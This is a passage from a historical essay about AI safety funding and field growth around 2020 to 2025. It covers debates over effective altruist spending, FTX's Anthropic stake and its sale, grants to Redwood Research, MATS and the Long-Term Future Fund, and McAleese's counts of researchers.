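In the spring of 2022, many people in effective altruism felt uneasy about the new money. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022), Nathan Young recalled living on about $12,000 a year after university and found it surreal that he could now apply for a salary five times as high. Student groups that had once felt guilty about eating in restaurants now held weekly restaurant dinners to attract members.

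In April 2022, George Rosenfeld warned in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* that such spending looked wasteful and self-serving. Rosenfeld was hearing more objections, including from committed members, to transatlantic flights and free retreats than to the movement's ideas. People who had joined to fight malaria were confused to hear that the movement had more money than it could spend well.

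Rosenfeld also worried about members' judgement. Effective altruism had once cost people money, so those who joined had usually thought hard about it. Now students who organised longtermist groups could get paid for it and fly to conferences around the world, so they had little reason to look for flaws in longtermism. Several organisers had told Rosenfeld that they were not convinced by it but were following the money. The danger was greatest in longtermist work, including much AI safety research, where it can take decades to find out whether a project has helped.

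To make clearer what such spending gave up, Rosenfeld suggested remembering that about $5,000 could save a life. At that rate, the Future Fund's first $20 million for AI could have saved about 4,000 people. A longtermist could reply that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction is worth more, but Rosenfeld worried that people who depended on longtermist grants would accept this reply too easily. Even so, Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile and did not want it to stop.

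Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, by contrast, saw people hesitate to spend money even when the benefits clearly exceeded the costs, and on joining the movement began to doubt that they took their ideals seriously. Todd thought frugality had been a useful signal of altruism because it was hard to fake, but that the movement now needed other signals, such as giving away a tenth of one's income. Ben West, who hired people for an effective altruist organisation, found that candidates asked why salaries were not far above market rates more often than they asked why salaries were so generous.

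All of this evidence was anecdotal and came from people who still followed the movement's forum. Anyone who had left in disgust at the spending was unlikely to join the discussion. Ryan Carey pointed out that the anecdotes could also overstate how much the spending put off potential recruits. The movement's frugal past had selected frugal members, so recruits were probably less bothered by high spending than existing members were.

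MacAskill replied in May, while he was on the Future Fund's team. He agreed that extravagance could repel morally serious people and that grants might distort what people believed. But he thought a movement with so much money could also fail by doing too little, and that this failure was harder to notice. He estimated that a 5 per cent return on Bankman-Fried's and Wang's assets would be about $1.5 billion a year, so their fortunes would keep growing even if the Future Fund gave away $300 million in 2022. By September, the fund had committed $160 million, about half that amount.

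He called for "judicious ambition", with funders keeping a high bar and closing weak projects but being more willing to try an idea and see whether it worked. He pointed to regranting as a way to protect independent thinking, because it let someone with an unfashionable idea seek money from many people instead of one. He expected funding to grow but warned that it could fall sharply if FTX crashed.

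Regranting only partly answered Rosenfeld. It brought in more opinions, but every regrantor was spending the same donors' money and needed the same small team's approval. MacAskill also had a stake in the outcome when he replied, since he was helping to give the money away.

### Anonymous regrantors and opportunists

A newcomer with an unfashionable idea also had no easy way to approach a regrantor, because the fund kept regrantors' names private. When a reader asked for the list in March, Aschenbrenner said there were no plans to publish it. When readers raised the question again after the June update, Jeff Kaufman guessed that publishing the names would flood regrantors with requests, and Carey feared that applicants would exploit the most lenient regrantor. Another commenter knew a former grantmaker who had quit partly because people kept flattering them.

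The same commenter acknowledged that secrecy made favouritism harder to detect. Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest to the fund, which saw their personal networks as an advantage. The open call had given everyone else a way to apply, so personal contacts mattered more when it ended and regranting continued. One sensible suggestion was for regrantors to describe their interests anonymously and accept applications through a form, which would have protected them while still letting strangers apply.

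Some people worried about outright opportunists. In *The vultures are circling* (2022), the pseudonymous CitizenTen reported that people online were discussing how to fake an interest in effective altruism to get grants. CitizenTen was particularly concerned about the Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 scholarships to teenagers and had received $5 million from the Future Fund. When pressed for evidence, CitizenTen admitted that the evidence was hearsay and anecdote and that the behaviour was not yet common.

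Others thought that even a modest number of dishonest recipients could do more damage than the loss of the money they took. They would have reason to hide failures and discredit anyone who might expose them, making it harder for funders to learn which projects worked. Sceptics replied that a newcomer might win a small first grant by saying the right things but would need results to get a larger one. This argument is more reassuring for a product such as Elicit than for alignment theory, where even experts disagree about what counts as a result.

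The low acceptance rate suggests that applicants to the open call rarely succeeded just by pretending. It is weaker evidence about regrants, where the fund relied on people's private knowledge of applicants and found few proposals harmful or inappropriate. People debated whether recipients were honest far more than whether donors were, though the donors' honesty turned out to matter much more.

### The investment in Anthropic

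Anthropic was less than a year old when it raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and Anthropic (2021) also named Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the non-profit Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz were two of the largest donors to AI safety.

Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in 2022, led by Bankman-Fried. Ellison, Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, invested about $500 million in all, which would be about 86 per cent of the second round if all of it went there. Some accounts date their investment to late 2021, so they may have committed the money months before Anthropic announced the round.

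In return for their money, Bankman-Fried's companies received about 13.6 per cent of Anthropic, which implies that the whole company was worth about $3.7 billion. Unlike a grantmaker, they could hope to sell their stake at a profit, and Anthropic did not have to report on a project or apply for a renewal. The money came from the businesses rather than the Future Fund, so it does not appear in the fund's grant totals.

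Anthropic had about 40 employees when it announced the second round, so the round came to about $14.5 million per employee. The company planned to spend the money on large-scale computing to study the safety properties of AI models. Few academic or charitable groups could pay for such research, since even Open Philanthropy's largest grants of the period would have covered less than a tenth of the round.

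### How the FTX estate sold its shares

After the bankruptcy, the shares belonged to the FTX estate, which had to raise money for customers and other creditors. By early 2024 the estate had not sold any of them, but its stake had fallen to about 7.8 per cent of Anthropic because the company had issued many more shares to new investors.

In February 2024, a bankruptcy court approved the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. The estate sold two thirds of the shares in March for about $884 million. Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024) lists an Abu Dhabi government fund as the largest buyer, at $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, bought almost $100 million worth. According to crypto.news' *FTX sells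 remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* (2024), the estate then sold the last 15 million shares at $30 each.

The sales raised about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried's companies had paid. None of the profit went to AI safety. The proceeds helped repay people who had lost access to their money on FTX, and covered less than a tenth of the at least $14.7 billion the estate planned to distribute.

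Anthropic's shares began trading on a stock exchange on 19 November 2026. At that day's closing price, the former FTX holding would have been worth about $43.3 billion, 32 times what the estate got for it, according to the Ukrainian financial news site Minfin, in *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). The estate could not have counted on getting that much, because limits on selling, taxes and the effect of such a large sale on the price would have reduced the proceeds. Keeping the shares would also have meant making creditors wait for years while their money depended on one risky investment.

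The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026) suggests a much higher value of $160 billion, which is 8 per cent of a company worth $2 trillion. But Anthropic kept issuing shares after 2024, so the holding would have fallen below 8 per cent. The $43.3 billion figure is more reliable.

Bankman-Fried has cited the investment in his appeals as evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers. HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* (2026) recounts that a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and that money he had taken from customers without their consent helped pay for investments such as Anthropic. The judge compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins.

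### Whether the shares count as AI safety funding

The investment could reasonably be counted as AI safety funding. Anthropic described itself as an AI safety and research company, and its early work included interpretability and methods for making language models more helpful and less harmful. Several of its investors also gave to AI safety charities. MacAskill said that computing for the most safety-conscious AI laboratories could use up all the money available to effective altruism. A donor who believed this might prefer buying shares to making a grant, because the money would still fund the research and any profit could pay for more.

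Bankman-Fried says this was part of his motive. In 2026 he told The Economist that Anthropic was promising but far from a sure bet, and that it stood out because it took its duty to have a positive impact seriously. He was seeking a pardon at the time, so he had an obvious reason to present the purchase as public-spirited. However, Anthropic was openly presenting itself as a safety company when he led the round, and he was interested in AI risk before he invested.

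The main objection is that most of the money paid for building more powerful AI. Anthropic said in 2021 that it wanted to make models "more capable, general, and reliable". The same computing power can help researchers study a model's dangers and help a company compete, and some people in AI safety believe that such competition increases the risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the company's stock market prospectus that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus is weak evidence of what investors intended in 2022, but better evidence of what their money helped to create.

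A compromise is to count only what Anthropic spent on safety research. McAleese's estimates of the size of its safety team and the cost of a researcher imply that it spent between $3 million and $24 million in 2023. Experiments on the largest models could cost more, but this range is still a much better guide to the amount of safety work than the $580 million Anthropic raised. Counting only this spending also avoids comparing a company's capital, which may last for years, with annual grants.

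Counting investment in Anthropic as AI safety funding greatly increases the totals. The four main funders granted less than $200 million for AI safety in 2021 and 2022 combined, while Anthropic's two rounds raised $704 million. FTX's $500 million alone was almost twice what those funders granted from 2019 to 2022, and about as much as FLI had raised from Buterin's tokens.

| Share of the 2022 total | Grants only ($117 million) | Grants and FTX's Anthropic shares ($617 million) |
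|---|---|---|
| FTX | 27% | 86% |
| Open Philanthropy | 62% | 12% |
| Tallinn's SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund | 10% | 2% |

Under the wider definition, which counts the investment in Anthropic as safety funding, FTX would look like the field's dominant funder in 2022, although Open Philanthropy supported far more of the field's independent researchers. The New York Times reported that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, a figure DeepLearning.AI repeated. That total is misleading in the same way, because Anthropic accounts for about 94 per cent of it and the other organisations shared roughly $30 million.

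Including the shares in the 2022 total would also exaggerate the fall in funding after FTX failed, making the 2023 drop 87 per cent instead of almost a third. But Anthropic had already received its money, and the FTX estate sold the shares for far more than Bankman-Fried's companies had paid. The Future Fund's grantees had given FTX no shares for the estate to sell.

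## From grants to jobs: Redwood Research and the MATS training programme

Redwood Research and the MATS training programme both started in 2021. Redwood used its grants to hire researchers and open a large shared office in Berkeley. MATS paired newcomers with experienced researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for some of this training and supported people who worked alone. The records of all three can help show whether AI safety was shorter of people or money.

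### Redwood's grants

Nate Thomas, Bill Zito and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood as a non-profit for applied alignment research, meaning experiments on real machine learning systems. They wanted to make theorists' safety ideas practical enough for AI companies to adopt. Paul Christiano, who had led language-model alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, proposed one of Redwood's first projects and joined its board.

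Redwood had almost no track record when it received its first large grants. Open Philanthropy recommended four in 2021, totalling $9.42 million, after an investigation by Beckstead. It then recommended $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022 and later another $5.3 million. All of this was general support, which Redwood could spend as it liked. SFF gave nearly $1.3 million. FTX's Future Fund also approved $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it.

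ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives figures from Redwood's tax filings:

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts received | 13.9 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 0.01 |
| Total spending | 2.3 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| Salaries and wages | 0.7 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Net assets at year end | 11.6 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Gifts over the four years totalled $35.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's three awards equal 72 per cent of that. Other donors, whose names are withheld from the public filings, must have given at least $4.5 million in 2021.

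Redwood spent a sixth of its income in its first year, then increased its spending more than fivefold in 2022. It had 38 employees that year, according to Intellispect, a website that republishes charities' tax filings. This figure includes office staff. The research team had at most 15 people, some of them on trial, or 20 with interns.

Redwood spent a total of about $336,000 per employee in 2022. Salaries made up 40 per cent of total spending, while premises cost $2.1 million and information technology $1.4 million. Several technical staff earned between $210,000 and $385,000. Todd assumed a cost of $100,000 per person a year in his illustration of the funding overhang. At Redwood's cost per employee, the overhang he calculated for 2021 would fall from $775 million to about $244 million.

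### The Constellation office

Of the first $21 million or so that Redwood received, about $7 million went to Constellation, an office it shared with other groups, and about $14 million to Redwood's own work. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* records another $3 million for the office in June 2023, when people from about 20 organisations were using it.

Constellation became a separate organisation that year. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* lists 13 employees and a $4.3 million transfer from Redwood. This transfer explains why Redwood's spending hardly changed in 2023. According to Siviq, another site that publishes tax filings, Redwood paid out $5.1 million in grants that year. Excluding these grants, its spending fell by about 41 per cent. By 2024 Redwood had only six employees, although some of the jobs it had created continued at Constellation.

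Constellation also housed some staff from Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, which paid Redwood for the space. Karnofsky was Redwood's unpaid treasurer in 2021 and 2022, and for part of that time he also handled Open Philanthropy's larger technical grants. Cotra, who took over the technical programme in late 2022, was an unpaid Redwood director from 2023 until August 2024.

A funder with a board seat can see problems early and does not have to rely on published papers. But its staff may find it harder to judge a group they help run and whose office they use every day. Other funders could not easily check that judgement because Redwood left much of its research unpublished.

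### The first experiment and the bootcamps

In August 2021 Redwood began trying to make a language model continue stories without describing an injury. Fictional violence was a stand-in for more dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving people. If the method worked, developers might later use it to prevent such behaviour in AI systems.

The main technique was adversarial training, in which people or other programs look for inputs that make a system fail, developers train the system on those failures, and the search begins again. Redwood hoped to make failures so rare that nobody could find any. In September 2022 its staff reported that they had fallen well short of this, as the model still described injuries when they sampled prompts at random.

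By then Redwood had also taken up interpretability. It ran a one-month course, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which taught practical programming skills to newcomers, most of them junior. A later programme, REMIX, temporarily brought in 30 to 50 people to apply Redwood's interpretability methods. These programmes gave a first experience of alignment research to many more people than Redwood could employ.

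### Criticism of Redwood's early work

In March 2023 a group of critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They praised one of its interpretability papers but thought it no more impressive than work by two independent researchers or two doctoral students. They found Redwood's overall output underwhelming for its budget. Major machine learning conferences had accepted only two of its papers, and the critics who had seen unpublished work generally thought it weaker.

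The critics mainly blamed a lack of senior machine learning researchers. They compared the experience of Redwood's most senior one, who had spent four years at OpenAI, to that of a new PhD graduate. They also argued that Redwood would have seen how hard its first project was if it had searched the existing literature better. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, yet on one standard test the best classifiers still got fewer than half the images right after an attacker made barely visible changes. Redwood's problem was harder because the project set no limit on how an attacker could change the text.

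Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor, replied that this way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. People had told him that several of his most successful projects would fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had taken too long to abandon approaches that were not working. After the first paper, it spent several months on simpler versions of the problem, when one or two months should have been enough. He acknowledged that unfamiliarity with the literature had caused some of the delay.

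Steinhardt had advised Redwood on this work, so he was not a neutral judge, but his admission of specific mistakes makes his defence more credible. The critics accepted that the choice of problem was reasonable, but thought that more reading beforehand could have given Redwood a new approach.

The critics also estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding as CHAI but did not produce 3.5 times as much. Redwood's tax filings suggest that the gap in spending was even larger. If a third of its 2022 budget paid for Constellation, the remaining $8.5 million was almost five times the $1.75 million that CHAI planned to spend that year. However, much of the difference was in salaries. An academic researcher in the area earned roughly $40,000 to $50,000 a year, while a fairly junior engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000. The critics estimated that about the same number of people worked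 on alignment at each organisation.

The critics' most serious complaints concerned working conditions. Current and former staff told them about burn-out, dismissals with little warning and job trials of up to four months. Outsiders cannot easily check these confidential accounts, and Redwood disputed the claim that its leaders gave workplace culture low priority. The critics acknowledged that Redwood was already making changes, such as giving people feedback or two months' notice before letting them go.

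About ten people had left by then, some of them laid off after changes in research direction. Redwood still had net assets of almost $11 million at the end of 2022, so a shortage of money doesn't explain these departures well. Redwood had hired quickly and then found that its plans needed to change, whereas MIRI had hired few people because it lacked a plan it trusted.

### MATS and its first funders

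MATS originally stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. It was first called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group of students and faculty who helped start it. Participants, called scholars, spent about two months on a research project under a mentor who worked in the field. They could then look for a job or apply for a grant to continue alone.

Its early funding came in several instalments:

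- $195,000 from Open Philanthropy, probably in 2021, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university groups with hiring and administration
- $316,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022
- $1.54 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022

SFF contributed indirectly by supporting the programme's host organisation. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the start-up Conjecture another $245,000 for MATS.

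Open Philanthropy made the November 2022 grant, which was almost five times the size of the June one, in the month that FTX collapsed. MATS therefore kept growing after the boom. About 60 scholars and 15 mentors took part in its fourth programme, in the summer of 2023. The three earlier programmes, the first of which was a very small pilot, had taken nearly 100 scholars in total.

The three instalments total $2.05 million, or about $21,000 for each scholar in those first three programmes. The true cost was probably higher, since other grants also paid for MATS, although some of the November money may have gone to the fourth programme. Even at twice $21,000, training one scholar would have cost about an eighth of what Redwood spent per employee in 2022.

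In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent said they were working on AI alignment, either in a job or independently, and about 1 per cent said they were working to make AI more capable. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had stayed in the field were probably more likely to reply. Even if everyone who did not reply had left the field, about 36 per cent of all alumni would still have been working on alignment.

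The survey cannot show how many of these people needed MATS to enter the field. The programme selected applicants who were already interested in alignment, and some would have entered without it. A randomised comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would provide better evidence.

Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship had less obvious results for AI safety. According to a December 2021 review of the field, more than half of the fellows chosen in 2018 and 2019 had published nothing relevant to AI safety in the previous three years, and only two had co-written a paper that the reviewer considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy had not intended the fellowship only for safety research and said that one aim was to build a community. The comparison with MATS, which also gave its scholars a relevant project and a supervisor, nonetheless suggests that paying talented people is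 not enough to get safety research from them.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Many people who finished a course or wanted to change careers applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. A small group of part-time and volunteer managers had traditionally run the fund, though by 2021 they could choose to be paid. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. A small grant could pay for several months of study or research, often for someone no organisation had yet hired.

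The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the fund's grants for all causes from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund made 327 grants worth $12.2 million, or about $9.1 million a year, up from roughly $5 million in 2021. It accepted 37 per cent of all applications, and half of those that managers did not reject at first glance. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

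The fund supported Alexander Turner's research career in stages. He received $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI systems would seek power over their surroundings, and another $30,000 in 2021 for work on avoiding side effects. The fund added $31,500 to his pay for a fellowship at CHAI in 2022 and later approved $220,000 for a full year of research. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the last grant, strongly disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions, but supported the work because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka had expected and had partly changed his mind.

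In another case Habryka had to rely much more on other people's opinions. The fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of Kosoy's pay for two years of mathematical alignment research, with MIRI paying the other half. Habryka had not engaged much with the central research programme and had found nobody who could explain it simply, but he had heard good things about it and been impressed by Kosoy's contributions to online discussions.

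When setting such grants, Habryka started with what a person could earn in industry and subtracted 30 per cent. He thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. Someone who could earn $200,000 at a company would therefore start at $140,000, or at $168,000 to $196,000 if self-employed. He wanted to pay enough to attract people who might otherwise join a company, but not so much that the grants appealed to people who mainly wanted well-paid work with little supervision.

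The December 2021 review credited the fund with making independent safety research a viable occupation. The reviewer was more sceptical about paying people simply to improve their skills, and criticised the fund's website for leaving out several temporary managers and about 55 recent grants worth $3.5 million. Donors could not properly assess the fund without asking for this information privately.

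The fund depended on larger donors. By its own estimate, it got about 45 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and SFF also supported it. Asya Bergal chaired the fund while also working for Open Philanthropy. Applicants could get a second opinion from the fund, but much of the money came from the same few people. In 2023 the fund had to put some promising grants on hold.

### Were people or money scarcer?

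The December 2021 review also covered how much organisations spent and how much they held in cash and pledges. The table shows these amounts for nine groups that gave full figures.

| Organisation | Spent in 2021 ($ million) | Planned for 2022 ($ million) | Cash and pledges ($ million) | Years of planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 1.25 | 1.75 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| MIRI | about 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 5.2 |
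| Ought | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| AI Safety Camp | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| BERI | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| AI Safety Support | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| AI Impacts | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

Together the nine organisations held $50.7 million, enough for more than three years of planned spending. But CHAI and MIRI held four fifths of it. The other seven together had only enough for about 15 months, less than the roughly 18 months the reviewer considered a reasonable reserve.

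CHAI was not short of money. Its new five-year grant from Open Philanthropy was then worth about $2.2 million a year, roughly 1.8 times what it spent in 2021. The pandemic had helped to make donors richer, but it also kept CHAI, one of their main grantees, from spending much more that year, as it had planned.

Other well-known groups also had enough money. Redwood said extra money would not increase its output much. The Alignment Research Center was looking for staff but not donations, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had enough cash for two or three years and was not actively raising more. The reviewer, who was choosing where to donate, concluded that many groups doing the best research were companies or were already well funded.

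The smaller groups were in a very different position. AI Impacts had shrunk to one or two people for most of 2021 and wanted to more than double its spending, but had only enough money for six months of its planned budget. AI Safety Support, which coached people entering the field, hoped to spend almost four times as much as in 2021. Another $500,000 could determine whether groups like these hired anyone. The reviewer asked organisations which other recipient they would most like to see funded, and they chose the Long-Term Future Fund far more often than any other. The reviewer also gave to the fund, hoping it could become rich enough for skilled researchers to build careers on its grants.

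There was no particular shortage of people who wanted to enter the field. The fund received about 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. More readily available funding may explain part of the first increase, but applications kept rising after FTX failed, when AI was getting much more public attention. These figures overstate the supply of AI safety researchers because many applicants worked on other causes or were not ready for a research job.

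Money helped to attract people who had other options. Lightcone, which ran LessWrong and a shared office, began to pay salaries only about 30 per cent below the market rate. This was unusually generous for an effective altruist organisation and helped to raise its spending from $500,000 in 2020 to $1.3 million in 2021. Higher pay can bring in a good programmer within months, but that programmer needs years to learn how to choose research problems and supervise others.

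Experienced researchers were probably the scarcest resource. Redwood could hire junior staff quickly, but its critics heard that many of the REMIX projects failed for lack of supervision. MATS had about four scholars for each mentor and could not grow much without more mentors. Donors could pay newcomers to train, but more money could not quickly increase the number of people able to teach them.

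Money was still more useful to newcomers and small groups than the reserves of MIRI and CHAI suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, when longtermist projects had less money available. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year, so most of the work it supported during the boom would have qualified even when money was scarcer.

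## How many organisations and positions were added

Stephen McAleese counted about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work in 2022. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives figures of about 600 and 500.

McAleese made the first count in the last months of the boom, so the difference between the two counts mostly measures growth after FTX failed. Nobody made a comparable count in early 2020, so the best evidence for the pandemic years is the list of organisations behind the 2025 count, which gives each one's founding year.

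### How McAleese counted

In 2022 McAleese estimated the number of researchers at each organisation using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and answers from people who worked there. The estimates came to 197 technical researchers at 21 organisations. McAleese then added 80 people who worked elsewhere, such as independent researchers, students and participants in MATS. These were found mainly by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. This brought the technical total to 277, with a range of 99 to 558. The non-technical total was 86, with a range of 41 to 203.

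Hilton reached a similar figure soon afterwards. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, put the field at about 400 people (90 per cent confidence interval 200 to 1,000), three quarters of them in technical research. The two estimates may rely on some of the same staff lists, so their agreement only modestly supports either.

For the 2025 count, McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications. The final number for each group was "an intuitive guess". The numbers for active technical groups added up to 604 FTEs.

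This count has no large category for people outside organisations, so it is fairest to compare it with the 197 in 2022, which makes the increase threefold instead of twofold. But some of the increase comes from better searching. About 143 of the 604 people work at groups that, by McAleese's dates, already existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's technical list. The largest of these groups are MATS and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 people each. Some of MATS's people may have been among the 80 that McAleese counted separately.

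McAleese also fitted curves to the data for 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organisations grew by 24 per cent a year and their staff by 21 per cent, doubling about every 3.2 and 3.6 years respectively. Straight lines fitted the non-technical data well, and McAleese put growth there at about 30 per cent a year. That percentage can only be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year. The technical curves assume a constant percentage growth rate, so they cannot show a burst of growth during the pandemic.

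### New groups by founding year

The table counts the groups in McAleese's 2025 lists by the year they started. The staff figures are from 2025, or the last known figures for groups that have closed.

| Year started | Technical groups | Their staff | Non-technical groups | Their staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 13 | 134 | 17 | 212 |
| 2020 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 2 | 26 |
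| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 7 | 88 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 11 | 96 |
| 2025 | 5 | 24 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 69 | 629 | 45 | 489 |

The original technical list had two entries for Apart Research, which runs research events for newcomers, one with 10 staff and the other with 40. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced them with a single entry of 30. The article still gives the number of technical organisations as 70, but its corrected table has 69. It gives the number of non-technical organisations as 49 but lists 45. Six organisations appear in both lists because they do, or have done, both kinds of work: OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the British government's AI safety institute. The figures for 2025 cover only part of the year.

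Between 2016 and 2019, an average of two technical groups started each year, with none in 2019. Nine started in 2021 and 14 in 2022. Over the three years from 2020 to 2022, the total number of groups tripled from 13 to 39. It grew by 44 per cent a year, almost twice the rate of McAleese's fitted curve. By 2025, another 30 groups had started and three had closed.

Non-technical organisations followed a different pattern. Only eight started between 2020 and 2022, compared with 18 in the following two years.

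Several of the technical dates are doubtful:

- David Krueger's Cambridge group appears under 2016, but Krueger joined the university in 2021.
- Dawn Song's group at Berkeley appears under 2020, although Song had been a professor there since 2007.
- The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague appears under 2023, although McAleese had counted two researchers there in 2022.
- METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also appears under 2023, but it began the year before as a team inside the Alignment Research Center.
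- Constellation appears under 2021, when it was still part of Redwood.

If Krueger's group is dated to 2021, Song's to before 2020, the Prague group and METR to 2022, and Constellation to 2023, the yearly numbers for 2020 to 2023 become 2, 9, 16 and 9. The rise during the boom remains after these corrections and looks slightly steeper. Dates for university groups are still the least certain, because a professor can turn to safety research years after opening a laboratory.

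### How many people the new groups employed in 2022

The 26 technical groups that started from 2020 to 2022 had 252 staff in McAleese's 2025 list. Many of these groups hired most of their staff later, so this total does not measure how many technical jobs the boom created.

McAleese's historical staff graph has this problem. It uses each group's present number of staff for every year since the group began. For example, it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010, when the company was new and had no safety team of that size. One reader who had been in the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people in the world were working on existential risk from AI that year, while the graph shows about 50. McAleese agreed that the graph was too high.

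The 2022 count is based on the more realistic assumption that each group grows steadily from its first year. If DeepMind's team had grown this way from one person in 2010 to 30 in 2025, it would have had about 11 people in 2015 and 20 in 2020. Under the same assumption, the 26 groups would have had about 58 staff in 2022.

McAleese's 2022 list provides a better figure. It included 13 technical groups that had started since 2020, which employed 87 of the 277 technical researchers McAleese found, or about a third. Anthropic had 15 of these, Redwood had 12, and the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research and Conjecture had 10 each. The list missed some new groups, so the true number of researchers at new groups was probably somewhat higher than 87, but well below 252.

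New groups employed very few people in non-technical work. Of the eight that started from 2020 to 2022, only Epoch AI was on the 2022 non-technical list, with four researchers. Older organisations added many more researchers. McAleese estimated that GovAI grew from 10 researchers in 2022 to 40 in 2025, and CSET from 10 to 20.

### Which new groups had grants

The table divides the technical groups that existed by the end of 2022 into three types, using McAleese's dates. The first row includes training programmes, a Harvard student team and people who work alone.

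| Type | Before 2020 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, programmes and individuals | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| University laboratories | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Companies | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 13 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 39 |

At least seven of the 26 new groups had received money from Open Philanthropy by the end of 2022. Redwood, MATS, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research and Epoch AI received grants, and Constellation shared Redwood's. These seven had 77 staff in the 2025 list, or 31 per cent of the staff at the 26 groups.

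The four new companies were Anthropic, Conjecture, Aligned AI and Lakera, which sells security software for AI systems. Donors to AI safety bought shares in Anthropic, and if its 40 staff count as donor-funded, the proportion rises to 46 per cent.

Nine of the new groups were university laboratories, including those of David Bau at Northeastern, Sharon Li at Wisconsin and Yaodong Yang at Peking University. Universities normally pay their professors' salaries, so most of these groups could have existed without the donors, though they may have used donors' money to hire students or buy computing. For example, academics could apply to Open Philanthropy's 2022 call for alignment projects, and Max Tegmark, whose MIT group is on the list, co-founded FLI.

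The remaining six were EleutherAI, Apart Research, Dovetail Research, the training programme PIBBSS, the Harvard student team and the independent researcher Stephen Byrnes. Groups like these often depend on small grants, so seven is the minimum number that the donors supported.

### What the headcounts miss

A member of CHAI gave the most detailed criticism of the 2025 count, in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese put CHAI's technical staff at 10, but the commenter estimated 18. The 2022 figure was 25. By McAleese's numbers, CHAI had shrunk by more than half, but at least part of the difference was measurement error.

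The commenter also argued that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups, which left out the many academics who do safety research without using that label or belonging to such a group. McAleese accepted this. In an earlier comment on *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, McAleese suspected that safety work in universities was growing faster than the number of people in new effective altruist organisations.

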